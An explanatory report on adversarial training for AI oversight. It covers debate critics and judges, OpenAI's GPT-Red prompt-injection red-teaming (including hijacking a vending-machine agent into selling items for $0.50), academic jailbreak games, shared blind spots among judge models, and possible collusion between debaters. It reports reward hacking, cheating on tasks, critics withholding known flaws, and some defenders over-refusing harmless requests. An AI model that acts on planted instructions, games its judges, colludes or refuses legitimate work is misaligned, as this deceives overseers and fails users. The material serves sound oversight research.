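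The habit of gaming tests spread most readily to other tasks, but an Auditor trained to spot it was among the least able to recognize the exploits it spread into. An Auditor trained on all three kinds of exploit did nearly as well on each as one trained on that kind alone. The practical answer for a developer is therefore to train the Auditor on as many kinds as possible, though the developer has to know about them first.

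### What remains without correct labels

Some methods can label exploits without an answer key, but each covers only part of the problem. A second reward model can label an exploit that fools one model but not the other. Damaging a text on purpose gives a reliable label, but only for damage that a program can inflict. No program is guaranteed to turn a sound argument into a subtly false one unless it starts from a problem with a known answer.

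DeepSeek's automatic labels take this method furthest and show its limits most clearly. Suppose a single critique has a 10% chance of detecting a certain flaw. If the critiques are independent, all 64 will miss it in only about one in 850 proofs with that flaw. If the chance is one in a thousand, all 64 will miss it 94% of the time. The procedure then labels the flawed proof as correct, and the next round of training teaches the verifier to approve such proofs. More checking therefore helps mainly with flaws that the verifier already detects some of the time. Having experts check a random sample of approved proofs would show how common the missed flaws are, but it would require some expert labels indefinitely.

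Another hope is that a judge trained in subjects with known answers could work in subjects without them. The OpenAI team expected that training on many subjects might make this possible, but its experiment used a single set of grade-school problems. Transfer between programming and the other tasks was weak in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason for caution, though three tasks are too few to settle the matter.

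A developer would also have trouble telling whether the verifier had become sound. A sneaky prover may stop finding exploits because the verifier is sound, or because the prover has settled on wrong answers that everyone involved takes to be right. All of these teams told these cases apart with an answer key, human graders or a separate model that they trusted more than the judge.

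## Red-team models used to train deployed systems

Correct labels are easier to get when the exploit is an attempt to hijack an AI agent, because trainers can often check what the agent did next. An agent that reads email or web pages may encounter instructions planted by an outsider, an attack called *prompt injection*. OpenAI trained a red-team model, GPT-Red, to write such instructions, and used its attacks to train the GPT-5.6 models. Most of the evidence about the results comes from OpenAI itself.

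### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red practised three kinds of attack. In an *indirect* injection, the planted text comes from a third party, such as the author of a web page. In a *direct* injection, a user tries to override rules that the developer has set. A *jailbreak* is a request designed to get a model to produce forbidden content. According to the *GPT-Red* paper, a round of training for an indirect injection goes roughly as follows:

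1. The trainers choose a task, such as searching a company's files, and one of several defender models to carry it out.
2. They give GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak (simulated) private data, and one place where it may write, such as the body of an email.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final attack.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
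5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns reward for resisting it and finishing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the fourth step, GPT-Red could win by changing parts of the task that no real attacker could reach, which would be a red-team model's version of judge hacking. The defender must finish its task so that it can't win by doing nothing.

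The team started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series, and the team calls it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. This avoids a risk in Google DeepMind's debate experiment, where the same weights learned to bluff as Bob and produced Alice's answers.

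OpenAI had already used weaker versions of GPT-Red to train earlier products. The paper dates this from GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's *GPT-Red* blog post dates it from GPT-5.3.

### Keeping the attacks varied

An attacker that relies on one trick can teach a defender to resist only that trick. In early runs with a single defender, OpenAI's attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against several defenders with different weaknesses rewarded it for learning each one's weaknesses. In one run, the team trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten one defender on the other eight. Those attacks did not always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to particular defenders.

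Training the defender alongside the attacker also helps. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker did well against the defender it had trained with but worse against unfamiliar ones, and was more likely to repeat itself. In a run where both sides learned, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at beating defenders from every stage of training. The attacker therefore kept its old skills as it learned new ones, which is some evidence against cycling.

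Liu and colleagues found that letting the defender learn made attacks 17.8% more diverse in meaning. When the defender was fixed, some of the attacker's success came from changing the requests it was supposed to disguise.

Wen and colleagues object that varied attacks aren't necessarily effective. They instead tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. The attackers improved early on, but further progress grew harder as the defenders adapted.

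### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). The security company Gray Swan led that work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. Part of this lead comes from testing attacks before submitting them, since GPT-5.5 without red-team training did about as well as people when it couldn't test its attacks and much better when it could. OpenAI also cautions that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

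GPT-Red also succeeded against an agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it, also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then tested how well GPT-5.6 resisted attacks:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeed |
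| GPT-Red's indirect injections, in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% succeed |
| Injections that people wrote for the competition | None succeed, after correcting one grading error |
| Strong attacks, data sets and a type of task kept out of training | The model defends successfully more than 50% of the time in each test, and 89% in the best |

The 0.05% figure needs the most caution. GPT-Red finished training against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had the advantage of adapting last, since GPT-Red's weights never adapted to it. GPT-Red could still revise its drafts after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, so the test was not entirely static. A harder test would train a new attacker against the finished model, much as Anil and colleagues optimized messages against their frozen verifier.

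The held-out tests are more informative about new attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one data set from each kind of task and all tasks in which an agent writes software. The model often failed these tests, although grading errors account for some of the failures. The team writes that "robustness remains far from solved".

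OpenAI ran a smaller experiment on direct injections to check whether the attacker needs to learn. It trained defenders against a frozen model, a frozen model that could rehearse, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. OpenAI plots the three curves but doesn't state the size of the gap in the text.

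That experiment isolates the effect of a learning attacker better than comparisons between products do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores on one set of known injections in search results and other tool outputs of 0.42 for GPT-5.1, 0.57 for GPT-5.2, 0.70 for GPT-5.4 and 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. The scores rose while OpenAI was using GPT-Red and its precursors, but each new model also differed from the last in many other ways.

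A model can also resist attacks by refusing legitimate work. OpenAI says that it tested for this and found that normal capabilities were unaffected.

### Results from outside OpenAI

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these results come from OpenAI's own test environments and still need independent confirmation. A comparison outside those environments is less favourable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts on a benchmark of indirect injections. The chance was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 20.8%, and 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

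The 20% is consistent with OpenAI's figure of under 4%, which is an average per attempt. If the 15 attempts were independent, a 20% chance of at least one success would correspond to about 1.5% per attempt. A per-attempt rate can therefore understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes older tests by Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time, but an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time.

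OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red show each new model doing better than the last, while the outside benchmark shows almost no change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so the benchmark compares an earlier version of the method with a later one and doesn't measure the benefit of the method as a whole. Still, the result suggests some of the latest improvement is specific to the kinds of attack GPT-Red writes.

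Resistance to hijacking is also weak evidence about whether a model will game its own objectives. GPT-Red earned rewards for making defenders obey an outsider or produce forbidden content, not for exposing defenders that cheat on the tasks their users gave them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR calls its evaluation independent, though OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The system card also reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, though still rarely.

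### Smaller experiments with harmful requests

Three academic teams tested their attacker–defender games on a much smaller scale. In all three games, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests.

Liu and colleagues built Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues use separate models in AdvGame, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks is unsafe to use as a defender. Wen and colleagues also use separate models in MAGIC.

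All three teams trained the same two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. The last column gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a stronger model's.

| System | Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
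| Self-RedTeam | Qwen | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| AdvGame | Qwen | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% | 29.9 → 27.6 |
| MAGIC | Qwen | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 33.7 → 33.2 |
| Self-RedTeam | Llama | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| AdvGame | Llama | 58.6% → 6.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% | 29.9 → 32.8 |
| MAGIC | Llama | 65.9% → 14.7% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 24.2 → 24.1 |

The teams used different judges, so the table is better for comparing each model before and after training than for ranking the systems. Harmful replies fell in every case, but AdvGame's Llama model also began refusing about 30% of harmless requests that looked harmful. MAGIC barely changed the chat quality of these two models but lowered a larger Qwen model's chat quality score from 38.1 to 31.0.

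Some of the drawbacks depend on how the developer trains the model. Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into their training to preserve chat quality. With this mix, their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 37.2% of disguised harmful requests, and its chat score rose slightly to 38.1. Without the conversations, it complied with only 27.2%, but its chat score fell to 21.0. Paulus and colleagues retrained Self-RedTeam on Llama from its public code and measured much larger losses than Liu and colleagues had reported. The retrained model answered only 72.8% of the harmless requests, and its chat score fell from 29.9 to 13.1.

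The teams also tested whether a learning attacker makes training more effective. Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model complied with 50.5% of disguised harmful requests after training on a fixed set of attacks, and 37.2% after training against a learning attacker. In AdvGame, the rate was 16.6% with a fixed attacker and 8.5% with a learning one.

MAGIC seems to show the opposite, since its defender gave in to 12.7% of harmful requests after training against a frozen attacker and 19.8% after training against a learning one. But the defender trained against the frozen attacker was also less helpful. It answered 81.2% of a separate set of harmless questions, compared with 94.5% for the full method, and its chat score was 23.5 instead of 33.2. A defender that Wen and colleagues trained with no attacker also gave in to only 12.7% of harmful requests, but it answered just 49.6% of the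 disguised harmless ones. In MAGIC, then, a learning attacker mainly helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

In AdvGame, other design choices mattered more than whether the attacker learned. The judge normally picks the better of two replies. When Paulus and colleagues had it score each reply separately, the success rate of disguised harmful requests rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. Training rewards looked better with separate scores, even though test results were worse. The team takes this as a sign of reward hacking, although the two reward curves came from different judges. Generating the training games with each model's latest weights, instead of a running average of past weights, raised the success rate to 49.5%.

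All three defenders remained vulnerable to attacks unlike those in their training. In tests where an attacker could adapt over several turns, MAGIC lowered the share of harmful requests that eventually succeeded only from 94.9% to 85.4%. For AdvGame's Qwen model, the success rate of an adaptive method that writes readable prompts fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, but a method that uses the model's internals to construct unreadable text still succeeded 25.3% of the time. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately left such text out of their training.

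The judges may also have missed some harmful replies. Wen and colleagues used one classifier, Qwen3Guard, both to reward their models and to grade them in most tests. When Qwen3Guard graded replies to undisguised harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench, MAGIC cut the rate of harmful replies from 25.0% to 1.9%. When GPT-4o graded replies to what appear to be the same kind of requests, the rate fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. Self-RedTeam's model had trained with a different classifier but showed a similar gap, with 4.7% of replies graded harmful by Qwen3Guard and 19.4% by GPT-4o, so overfitting to Qwen3Guard can't be the whole explanation. The two tests may have differed in other ways, or both classifiers may misclassify some of the same harmful replies as harmless.

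### Why a hijacked agent is easier to judge than an argument

OpenAI's trainers often create what an attacker is supposed to obtain. If they give a defender a secret PIN and tell it never to reveal the number, a program can search the defender's reply for the digits. If the attacker's goal is to delete a directory, the trainers can look at the commands the defender ran. These checks show whether the attack worked, so the attacker can't win by persuading anyone that it did.

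By contrast, a critic such as Bob can earn reward by inventing an error in a proof, because checking his claim requires understanding the step he says is wrong.

Grading programs can also make mistakes. In one of OpenAI's direct-injection tasks, the developer's rules banned emojis and symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. The attacker had won through an ambiguity in the rules without exposing a real weakness. OpenAI's system card says the company later changed the grading to remove such ambiguities. Trainers can fix these errors fairly easily because anyone who reads the reply can see that the program was wrong, but a judge's mistake about a difficult proof is harder to spot.

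Jailbreaks fall between these two cases. A program can't determine how harmful an answer is, so OpenAI used its trainers' rubrics to score how close each reply came to the most harmful possible answer. It also had to filter out attacks that already contained the forbidden content and only asked the model to rework it, since those would have scored well without revealing anything new. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as resistant to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5, with no improvement like the one on injections. This may be because jailbreaks are harder to score, but GPT-Red had also trained less on them, and OpenAI regards the jailbreak test as provisional.

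The defender also has a simpler job than the judge in a debate. It can resist an indirect injection by recognizing that the planted text came from someone with no authority to give it orders, without deciding whether the text is true. The judge can't dismiss either debater on those grounds, because both are allowed to speak and either may be right.

The results with GPT-Red are good evidence that developers can run adversarial training at the scale of a production model, and that an attacker works better when it learns and faces varied opponents. They provide little evidence about whether a critic can help a judge who can't check the critic's claims. Developers could test this more directly by planting errors in difficult arguments and rewarding a critic for finding them, since they would know where the errors were. OpenAI's experiment with sneaky provers was similar, but it used grade-school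 problems with known answers. A critic trained on planted errors might still miss kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

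## Measurements of blind spots that competing systems share

A critic helps a judge only by noticing errors that the judge would have missed, so it matters how often the two miss the same ones. Suppose each misses a share p of all errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, they both miss 1% when their misses are independent and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. The same correlation causes a larger relative increase for more accurate checkers. Two checkers that each miss 1% of errors would both miss 0.01% if their misses were independent, but about 0.5% at a correlation of 0.5, or about fifty times as many.

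A system in training earns undeserved rewards from errors that the judge misses. If a critic has the same miss rate p as the judge, and their misses have correlation ρ, the critic catches a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the errors the judge misses. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, a critic that catches 90% of all errors catches only 45% of these. That could still be enough, because in the illustrative model of incentives, an opponent that wrongly overturned one sound answer in ten had to catch about 23% of exploits. This critic would fall below that only if ρ were above roughly 0.75. But the calculation assumes that the judge believes every true objection and that the mix of errors stays the same, whereas training favours errors that both the judge and the critic miss.

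### Models that give the same wrong answers

Most measurements of overlap use multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would pick the same option if their mistakes fell evenly on the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65.3%, of them. If they agreed on 80%, κ would be about 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability a model gives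 each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

The same team had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 others. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges still favored similar models after the team controlled for accuracy.

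In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They applied it to more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

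Sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on their joint errors by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. The team had architecture information only for Hugging Face, where sharing an architecture raised agreement by about 8 points. Accuracy still mattered after the team accounted for these factors. On Helm, their regression predicts that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, will agree on about 74% of their joint errors.

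Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. When the key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors than of a less accurate model's, because the accurate model makes fewer errors overall.

Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. The grading model overrated weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. This underrating matters for debate, where the judge is usually weaker than the solver.

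Forecasting questions produce even higher correlations. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.77. The models might have seen some outcomes in training, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The correlation was then 0.78.

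This figure overstates the models' shared blind spots. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if the events were coin tosses that nobody could predict better. The measure therefore combines shared misjudgement with unavoidable uncertainty. Some of the error does seem avoidable, because all three models tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes" and human forecasters on the same website were considerably more accurate.

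None of these measures tests whether a model can find a flaw in an argument. Two models that give the same wrong answer unaided might both recognize the mistake once a critic points to the faulty step, and models that usually give different answers might still accept the same persuasive argument. Goel and colleagues limited their measure to multiple choice because comparing free text is much harder, and they leave debate to later work.

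### Panels of judges

Studies of judging panels come closer, because the models assess text that someone else wrote. Researchers often summarize a panel of n judges by the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel of judges whose errors have a mean correlation of ρ is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judges, a limit it approaches as the panel grows. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no panel with that correlation could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one.

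The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one data set and better on two others. More complex methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose judges erred independently, even when the methods used the correct answers. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

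*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeats this kind of measurement with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs and were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula for joint misses gives about 7.4. The correlation is uncertain because each model made only about 30 mistakes, and its 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68.

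These figures don't carry over directly to debate. In a vote, a single judge that sees the flaw loses to two that don't, but in a debate, a critic that sees it can explain it and may change the judge's verdict. Cases like Kohli's 51 items, where no model could have raised the objection, are more worrying for debate.

### Self-play that fills the blind spot

These studies measure errors that models happened to make, whereas Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when training selects for errors that a judge accepts. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each of a set of grade-school maths problems. The same model then judged them without an answer key, and training made it favour the kind of answer it had accepted over the kind it had rejected. Zhou calls this self-play, but the training didn't reward any player for exposing mistakes. Throughout,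 Zhou compared the results with an answer key that neither the judge nor the training used.

After two rounds, the model approved 94% of its answers to the test problems, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the approval rate did not become inflated and accuracy rose slightly.

The new errors also fooled judges that had played no part in the training:

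| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Strict panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The strict panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, yet it passed 65% of wrong answers on average across three training runs, and 55% in the run with the lowest rate. The whole panel newly accepted 255 wrong answers, including 117 that no member had accepted before training. The errors were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic rather than crude tricks, and they were shorter on average than the wrong answers accepted before.

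Statistical correlation between the judges' errors explains only a small part of the panel's failure. If the three judges had accepted wrong answers independently at the rates in the table, all three would still have accepted about 47% of them. Most of the failure came from each judge accepting too many wrong answers. All three tend to accept answers that look plausible, and training against one judge made answers look more plausible to all of them.

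Using the panel's verdict as the training reward did not help either. The panel then accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%, and a larger judge outside the panel accepted 85%, up from 56%.

### Making the judge answer first

The judge, Qwen3-4B, could have caught these errors, since it solves 93% of the problems on its own. Zhou concludes that seeing a finished answer anchors the judge to it. When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the other answer remained visible throughout. The same requirement lowered a Llama judge's acceptance rate to 3.5%.

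A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong. Zhou then repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The change stopped the exploits, but the model's accuracy in mathematics again stayed flat.

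This remedy depends on the judge being able to do the task itself. Zhou tested it on programming problems by picking the judge's favourite of 16 candidate programs instead of training. Having the judge answer first narrowed the gap between its approval rate and the true success rate from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

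Shared wrong answers weaken the remedy further. If a judge failed half of the problems the solver got wrong, and repeated the solver's mistake in 60% of those cases, it would accept 30% of the solver's wrong answers. The remedy also needs a short final answer that can be matched exactly, so it would be easy to add to Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment but much harder to add to a debate about a research plan.

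For Zhou's main result, the model had to answer in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has little room to exploit the judge. With full reasoning, the model started out right 84% of the time on a related set of problems, and the gap was only 9 points. On a test of common misconceptions, where it started at 89%, no gap appeared. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the exploits took hold in three of five runs.

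Zhou also notes that debate works differently, because an opponent can point out the error. The study shows that adding judges is a poor substitute for an opponent, but it leaves open how well an opponent would do against answers like these.

### Go programs and the opponents they never met

In an older example, the Go program KataGo became superhuman by playing against itself, but self-play failed to expose one of its weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a separate program trained only to beat KataGo. The attacker won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until the attacker captured it. The attacker otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

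The rules of Go determine the winner, so the mistake did not come from a faulty judge. KataGo's copies never exploited it because they misread the same positions, so training provided little signal to correct it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The original attacker had won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo.

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The strengthened program never lost to the original attacker, but retraining the attacker brought its win rate back to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence.
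- The team trained KataGo against an attacker for nine rounds, with each side adapting in turn. A new attacker then beat the final version in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Its win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions per move.
- The team built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. An adapted attacker beat it in 78% of games.

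The third result rules out the original type of network as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents of similar strength and style may never explore the positions that would expose its weaknesses. They didn't test this directly, and they say the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. The defences made attacks require more resources, and the defended programs held up well against any attack they had already faced.

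Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two such methods on the video game Street Fighter. Almost all the players they produced were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a program trained to exploit them eventually beat every one more than half the time.

### Missing a flaw and declining to report it

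Copies of KataGo could not detect the weakness. A critic in a debate, however, may detect a flaw and not mention it, and the transcript looks the same either way. When Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic, Bob, to mislead the judge, Bob at first often failed to point out glaring errors in Alice's solutions or accepted plainly wrong mathematics. These critiques do not show whether Bob missed the errors or was following the prompt.

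A critic that can't find a flaw needs more ability, more time or different training, whereas one that finds the flaw but doesn't report it needs a better incentive to do so. The second critic may not be trying to deceive anyone. If the judge tends to ignore subtle objections, or the critic has only a hundred words, it may get a higher reward for raising a more obvious objection to something else.

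One way to tell whether a model can't find an error or just doesn't report it is to change what the model is rewarded for. When rewarded based on the answer key, Bob learned to classify solutions more readily than he learned to persuade the judge, so his silence about an error in a debate is weak evidence that he couldn't have found it. This test works less well on a model that deliberately hides what it knows, because the model could do the same during the test. Error-correlation studies have the same limitation, since they count deliberate errors as ones the model couldn't avoid.

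### Cooperation against the judge

Two players might also stay silent about each other's errors. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post that even in theory, debate gives accurate verdicts only if both players try as hard as they can to win. A zero-sum reward makes them opponents only to the extent that they pursue it. If both models had another goal, such as getting a certain flawed answer approved, the critic would have no reason to point out the flaw. Copies of one model are especially likely to share goals, and a weaker judge might not notice that neither was trying to win.

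Google DeepMind's team replies that training can start before the models are misaligned enough to collude, and can then discourage any move towards collusion. Suppose Bob notices a real error. He earns 0.75 if he reports it, because six of the judge's eight votes then go against Alice, but 0.25 if he lets it pass, because only two do. Training therefore reinforces reporting, and the first small step towards silence lowers Bob's reward before the two players can settle into colluding.

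The argument also works when Alice and Bob share weights. Their rewards then always add up to one, and the model as a whole gains nothing when either side wins, but training credits each piece of text with the reward of the role that wrote it, so Bob still learns to write critiques that win.

This is a good argument about the direction of training, but it relies on conditions that nobody has tested together. Developers would have to know that the starting model isn't already colluding, which will likely become harder to verify as starting models become more capable. Bob would have to report real errors at least occasionally, because training can't strengthen something he never does. The judge would also have to reward true reports more than silence. In the mathematics runs, Bob became more combative over time, which is the opposite of collusion, but those models had no apparent reason to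 cooperate, so the runs are weak evidence about models that do.

Joint training can produce coordination that no one designed. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that racing agents trained together learned to coordinate, but that the coordination broke down against unfamiliar opponents. Racers all benefit from avoiding collisions, so the case differs from a zero-sum debate. It still suggests testing a trained critic with a solver it has never encountered, to see whether the critic flags errors that it used to let pass.

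### How far the remedies go

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the most capable models from different companies had a mean error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one gave a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8.

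That result is hard to apply to debate, because a critic generally has to be better than the judge at checking solutions, and the partners with the most independent errors were the weaker ones. Even in voting, the benefit was mixed. The combined panel was right 91.5% of the time on one data set, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, but on another it beat those three by 71.3% to 68.0%. A developer choosing a critic should therefore measure how many of the judge's misses each candidate catches, instead of assuming that a different company's model will catch more.

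Giving Alice and Bob separate weights would keep Bob's bluffing out of Alice and stop the two roles from interfering with each other's learning. It probably wouldn't do much about shared blind spots if both players started as the same model. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from one Qwen model with different random seeds, and the judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge helped about a tenth as much as adding an independent one would have. Separate weights also don't prevent collusion, because two models with the same training history could still have the same goals.

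*Planted errors with known answers* measure how often the critic catches what the judge misses, which is the quantity that matters most. They also let developers reward a critic for a correct report regardless of the judge's verdict, which helps distinguish errors the critic didn't detect from those it detected but didn't report. A small set gives only a rough estimate. If the critic and the judge both miss 5 of 100 planted errors, the true rate of shared misses could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

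During training, a solver can also learn to make errors unlike any that were planted. Zhou's strict panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% or more later, a rise that a test run only before training would have missed. The test set would therefore need new errors from the current solver as training continues.

Facing several opponents stops a player from relying on one opponent's habits, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-Red against several defenders. The racing agents trained mostly against their own earlier versions, but a quarter of their opponents came from a fixed group of 20 with different styles, because copies of one agent tend to share habits. Several critics trained from one model might differ in style and still overlook the same mathematics, so variety helps only if the critics also notice different things.

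Some weaknesses will probably remain, as they did in Street Fighter. To look for them in debate the way the Go researchers did, one would train a new solver to get wrong answers past the frozen critic and judge. This requires an answer key to tell which successes are exploits, so for now it is practical in subjects such as mathematics.
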